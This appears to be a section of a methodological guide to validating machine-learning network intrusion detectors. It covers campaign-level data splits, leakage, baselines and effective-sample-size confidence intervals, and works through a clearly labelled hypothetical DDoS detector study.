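The split between training and test data should keep each unit whole, where a unit is whatever will be new when the detector is in use. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) illustrate this with medical data in *Model validation in machine learning*. If the claim is about new patients, 600 brain-wave recordings from 30 people count as 30 independent units, and all of a person's recordings belong on the same side of the split. For attack detectors, the unit may be a campaign, a host, a day or a network. Repeating a random split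 of flows a hundred times makes the average score more stable but doesn't support a claim about new campaigns, because flows from the same campaign can still fall on both sides of each split.

In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) compared two ways of splitting CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a dataset with 3.6 million flows and 126 separate packet captures. Attack recall was up to 14% higher when they split individual flows at random than when they kept each capture whole. But even in the stricter test, they shuffled about 850,000 flows of separately recorded benign traffic individually, so related benign flows were in both the training and test sets.

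Keeping captures whole also left the timestamp shortcut in place. The testbed's makers had recorded each type of attack in its own period, and adding timestamps to the features raised the best model's macro-F1 on unseen captures from 92.6% to 99.3%. A validation study therefore needs the single-feature audit as well as a suitable split.

Many public datasets don't identify campaigns. Campos had to use days to approximate some campaigns, and rejected the standard NetFlow conversions because they merge all flows into one file without time boundaries. Campos argues that researchers should consider a dataset unsuitable if it lacks the information needed for a sound split, instead of relaxing the test. That seems right for claims about new campaigns, but such a dataset may still be fine for debugging.

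An attack class also needs at least two campaigns, so that one can be used for training and another for testing. This rules out DDoS in CIC-IDS2017, but CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has three DDoS campaigns in Campos's grouping.

### Keep the test data out of training

Many preprocessing steps depend on the data. Scaling uses each feature's range or average, filling in missing values often uses a median, and feature selection uses the labels. Researchers should fit these steps on the training data only, then apply them unchanged to the test data. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this within each fold of a cross-validation, even for the medians and ranges behind its newly designed features. It also acknowledges that its random folds still split campaigns between training and test data, which inflates the scores despite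 the careful preprocessing.

Resampling is the riskiest of these steps. To balance the classes, researchers often create extra attack flows by copying existing ones or mixing the features of two similar ones. If they do this before splitting the data, the training set can contain copies or blends of test flows. The safe order is to split first and resample only the training portion.

Trivial baselines should go through the same tests as the new detector. They should include at least a program that always gives the same answer, a decision tree with one or two questions, and a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training flow. For floods, they should also include a limit on packets or connections per second. Arp and colleagues tried such a rule on a capture of the Mirai botnet spreading among internet of things devices, flagging ten-second windows with unusually high or low packet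 counts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets, compared with 88.2% for Kitsune, whose creators had published the dataset. The rule did well because the infection in this capture was conspicuous. It might fail on a real network, and Kitsune might be better at finding other attacks, but results on this dataset don't justify the more complex method.

After that, the researchers choose the model and its alarm threshold on separate validation campaigns and freeze both. Choosing the model on the test data is as harmful as setting the threshold there. Suppose 20 versions of a detector each have an 80% chance of catching any given campaign, and the test has 20 campaigns. If the versions made independent errors, the chance that at least one caught 19 or more would be 76%. The researchers would then report a detection rate of at least 95% for a detector whose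 true rate is 80%. Real versions make similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows as the researchers try more versions.

If the operator plans to retrain the detector regularly, the researchers should freeze and test the retraining procedure rather than a single trained model. In 13 replays of real traffic in its original order, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that always switching to the retrained model never did worse overall than keeping the original. They caution that this doesn't rule out harm on other networks.

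### Run the tests and report each class

Researchers should test the detector on the most available data first and the scarcest last, starting with held-out campaigns, then later traffic, then the untouched network. If the detector fails on held-out campaigns, they can improve it without having used up the data that are hardest to replace. Once they change the detector because of a test result, the data from that test become development data, and the final score has to come from other data.

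Roy and Minu's results show why an average isn't enough. LightGBM had a macro-F1 of 92.6% using only features that describe traffic behaviour. Its recall was above 99.9% for denial of service but 35.7% for ARP spoofing, in which an attacker redirects local traffic by impersonating another machine. It caught none of the DNS beaconing, in which infected machines contact their controller through address lookups. The data included so few beaconing flows that missing all of them barely affected the average.

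A useful report gives the number of flows, the number of campaigns and the four confusion matrix counts for every class. Readers can then calculate the usual scores and adjust precision to their own base rate. The report should also include recall for each campaign, at least in an appendix. Kapoor and Narayanan provide a 21-question form on which researchers explain why their training and test data are separate, why each feature is legitimate and why the test data represent the population their claim is about. Reviewers can't verify the answers without the code and data, but they can at least see what the researchers are asserting.

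### How little five campaigns can prove

Suppose a test set has 100,000 attack flows from five campaigns of equal size. A detector catches every flow in four of them and half of the flows in the fifth, so its recall is 90%. If all the flows were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 89.8% to 90.2%. That interval is far too narrow, because the detector could easily miss half of the flows in the next campaign, as it did in the fifth.

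The effective sample size is the number of independent flows that would give an equally precise estimate:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of flows, *m* is the number per campaign, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in results that lies between campaigns. It's 0 if flows from the same campaign are no more alike in being caught or missed than flows from different ones, and 1 if the detector always catches all of a campaign or none of it. In the example, the variance between the five recalls is 0.05 and the average variance within a campaign is also 0.05, so ρ is 0.5. Then

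n_eff = 100,000 / (1 + 19,999 × 0.5) ≈ 10

The 100,000 flows provide about as much information as ten independent observations. Recording more flows from the same five campaigns would hardly help, since even 1,000 flows from them in total would give an effective sample size of 9.95. When campaigns are large, the effective sample size is approximately the number of campaigns divided by ρ.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) studied a similar problem, in which a program classifies several texts by the same person. In simulations, the formula-based intervals were accurate only when corrected for both the effective sample size and the small number of people. The table applies both corrections to the example.

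| Assumption | 95% interval for a recall of 90% |
|---|---|
| 100,000 independent flows | 89.8% to 90.2% |
| Effective sample size of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Effective sample size of 10, estimated from only five campaigns | 46% to 99% |

These intervals use Wilson's formula, which moves the estimate slightly towards 50%. The textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly near 100%. For a detector with perfect recall, it gives an interval of zero width, however small the test.

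F1 and MCC have no equally simple formula, so researchers usually estimate their uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw a new test set at random from the original, with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores is the interval. Because flows are grouped into campaigns, researchers should draw whole campaigns rather than individual flows. Anglin also tested a version that draws people first and then redraws the texts within each person. For campaigns with thousands of flows, redrawing the flows within each campaign would make little difference.

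The bootstrap has a serious weakness with five campaigns, because no redrawn test set can contain a campaign worse than the worst one already seen. In the example, it gives an interval from 70% to 100%. If the detector had caught everything in all five campaigns, the interval would be 100% to 100%. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), on a different prediction problem, makes the same point about its own results from five datasets. Its intervals are narrow because the datasets gave similar results, which isn't evidence of a large effective sample.

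Counting campaigns gives a more realistic measure of uncertainty in such cases. If a detector catches all *G* campaigns in a test, the lower 95% confidence limit for the share of similar campaigns it would catch is 0.05^(1/*G*). This limit is 55% for five campaigns and 86% for 20, and it takes 59 campaigns to reach 95%. With one campaign, the limit is 5%, and there's no way to estimate how much results vary between campaigns. The DDoS traffic in CIC-IDS2017 comes from one afternoon's attack, so any confidence interval for DDoS recall on that dataset describes only that attack.

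False alarms tend to come from particular machines and days, so those are the units to resample when estimating the uncertainty in a false-positive rate. For a claim about other networks, the unit is the network, so a test on one new network has a sample size of one, even if it includes a million flows.

Scores can also vary more between test sets than between models. Over Roy and Minu's three random divisions of the captures, LightGBM, a random forest and a neural network had mean macro-F1 scores within 0.04 points of one another, but the standard deviation across divisions was 8.18 points for all three.

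### A worked example

The following study and its numbers are hypothetical. A company wants to sell a DDoS detector to universities and businesses. It claims that on a customer's network carrying a million benign flows a day, the detector catches at least 90% of flood campaigns and raises at most 100 false alarms a day.

The researchers get permission to launch five-minute floods against test servers on two working networks, one at a university (network A) and one at a business with different equipment and staff (network B). They use four flooding tools and vary the settings, target pages and attacking machines. The attacking machines also send ordinary traffic. The researchers leave a fifth type of attack, HTTP/2 Rapid Reset, out of the training data.

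| Data | Campaigns | Days of benign traffic | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, January to April | 60 | 72 | Training |
| Network A, January to April | 20 | 24 | Choosing the model and threshold |
| Network A, January to April | 20 | 24 | Test on new campaigns |
| Network A, October | 20 | 31 | Test on later traffic |
| Network B, January to April | 20 | 30 | Test on another network |
| Network A, January to April | 20 Rapid Reset | The 24 test days above | Test on a new attack type |

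The study uses each whole day of traffic, including any attack campaigns, for only one purpose, such as training or testing. It records the two networks over the same months so that a difference between them can't be due to the age of the data. Analysts check a sample of the alarms from every test day because the real background traffic may contain real attacks.

The researchers set the threshold so that the validation days have at most 100 false alarms each on average. They do the same for a simple rule that raises an alarm when a server receives too many new connections per second. A campaign counts as detected if the method flags at least half of its flows. For comparison, they also train and test a copy of the model on a random split of the flows from January to April. It catches 99.9% of the attack flows. The other tests give these results:

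| Test | Campaigns detected (95% interval) | False alarms per day | Detected by the simple rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New campaigns, network A | 20 of 20 (83–100%) | 110 | 17 of 20 | It detects new runs of these four tools on this network |
| Later traffic, network A | 18 of 20 (68–99%) | 240 | 17 of 20 | It still detects most floods, but exceeds the limit on false alarms |
| Network B | 12 of 20 (36–81%) | 1,900 | 16 of 20 | The claim fails on this network |
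| Rapid Reset, network A | 5 of 20 (9–49%) | 110 | 2 of 20 | It misses most attacks of this type |

The first row is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the model is better than the simple rule. The two methods disagreed on three campaigns, and the model was right each time. If they were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same method a quarter of the time.

The fall from 20 detected campaigns to 18 in October could easily be chance. The rise in false alarms is more convincing if it appears on most of the 31 days than if one new application caused it over a single weekend. One later month also can't show whether the detector is getting steadily worse or October was unusual.

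On network B, even the upper end of the interval is below 90%. The simple rule found more campaigns there, so the model would probably have been a waste of money for this customer. We can't tell from this one business how the detector would do at others, because the interval covers only variation between campaigns on network B. Likewise, the last row covers only Rapid Reset, and another new type of attack might be much easier or harder to detect.

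The company decides against a trial with the university's staff because the detector already produces more than twice as many false alarms as the staff said they would accept. It couldn't have discovered any of the detector's failures from the 99.9% score. It can use the October data to set a higher threshold, but it then needs traffic from November or later to test the new version. It can truthfully say that the detector caught every new campaign by four known tools on one network during the months covered by its training data.

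### What such a study costs

Launching all 160 attack campaigns in the example takes about 13 hours. Checking alarms on real traffic takes much longer, and so does finding two organisations that will allow the test.

Privacy is often the main obstacle. Flood writes that collecting a large amount of network data would almost certainly violate privacy laws. This is probably too pessimistic, because researchers have used traffic from internet exchange points and a large provider, though few of those recordings are public. Arp and colleagues accept that ethical and privacy concerns sometimes rule out a test on a live network. In that case, researchers can discuss the limits of their laboratory results.

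Independent networks are even scarcer. Many public datasets come from the same few institutes, so a test on five of them may involve only two or three independent designs. Researchers could test on more networks without sharing traffic by sending the frozen model to operators, who would run it and return only the counts for each campaign and day. This resembles the "common task framework" that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, in which a neutral party keeps a secret test set and scores everyone's models on it. They warn that such competitions can lead a field to pursue one accuracy measure at the expense of everything else. The secret test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because each published score helps the next team choose a model.

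Most research groups don't have the resources to run a full validation study for every idea, and they shouldn't have to. Testing on a public benchmark with a random split is quick and free, and it's a good way to find broken code. If a new model reaches only 70% on CIC-IDS2017, where a nearest-flow lookup gets 99.8%, the most likely explanation is a bug. Rerunning the benchmark after every code change will also catch many new errors before they affect the full study.

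Another advantage of public data is that anyone can repeat the experiment. Outsiders found most of the faults described in earlier sections because they could download the packets and check them. Testing a detector only on a company's own network may be more realistic, but readers have to take the result on trust. Arp and colleagues suggest using well-known datasets alongside more recent data from the intended application.

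Comparing models requires a fixed version of the benchmark, fixed flow-tool settings and a published list of the flows in the test set. Dataset makers could add a second list that holds out whole campaigns, along with the scores of a few trivial baselines. Researchers could then run the stricter test with almost no extra work.
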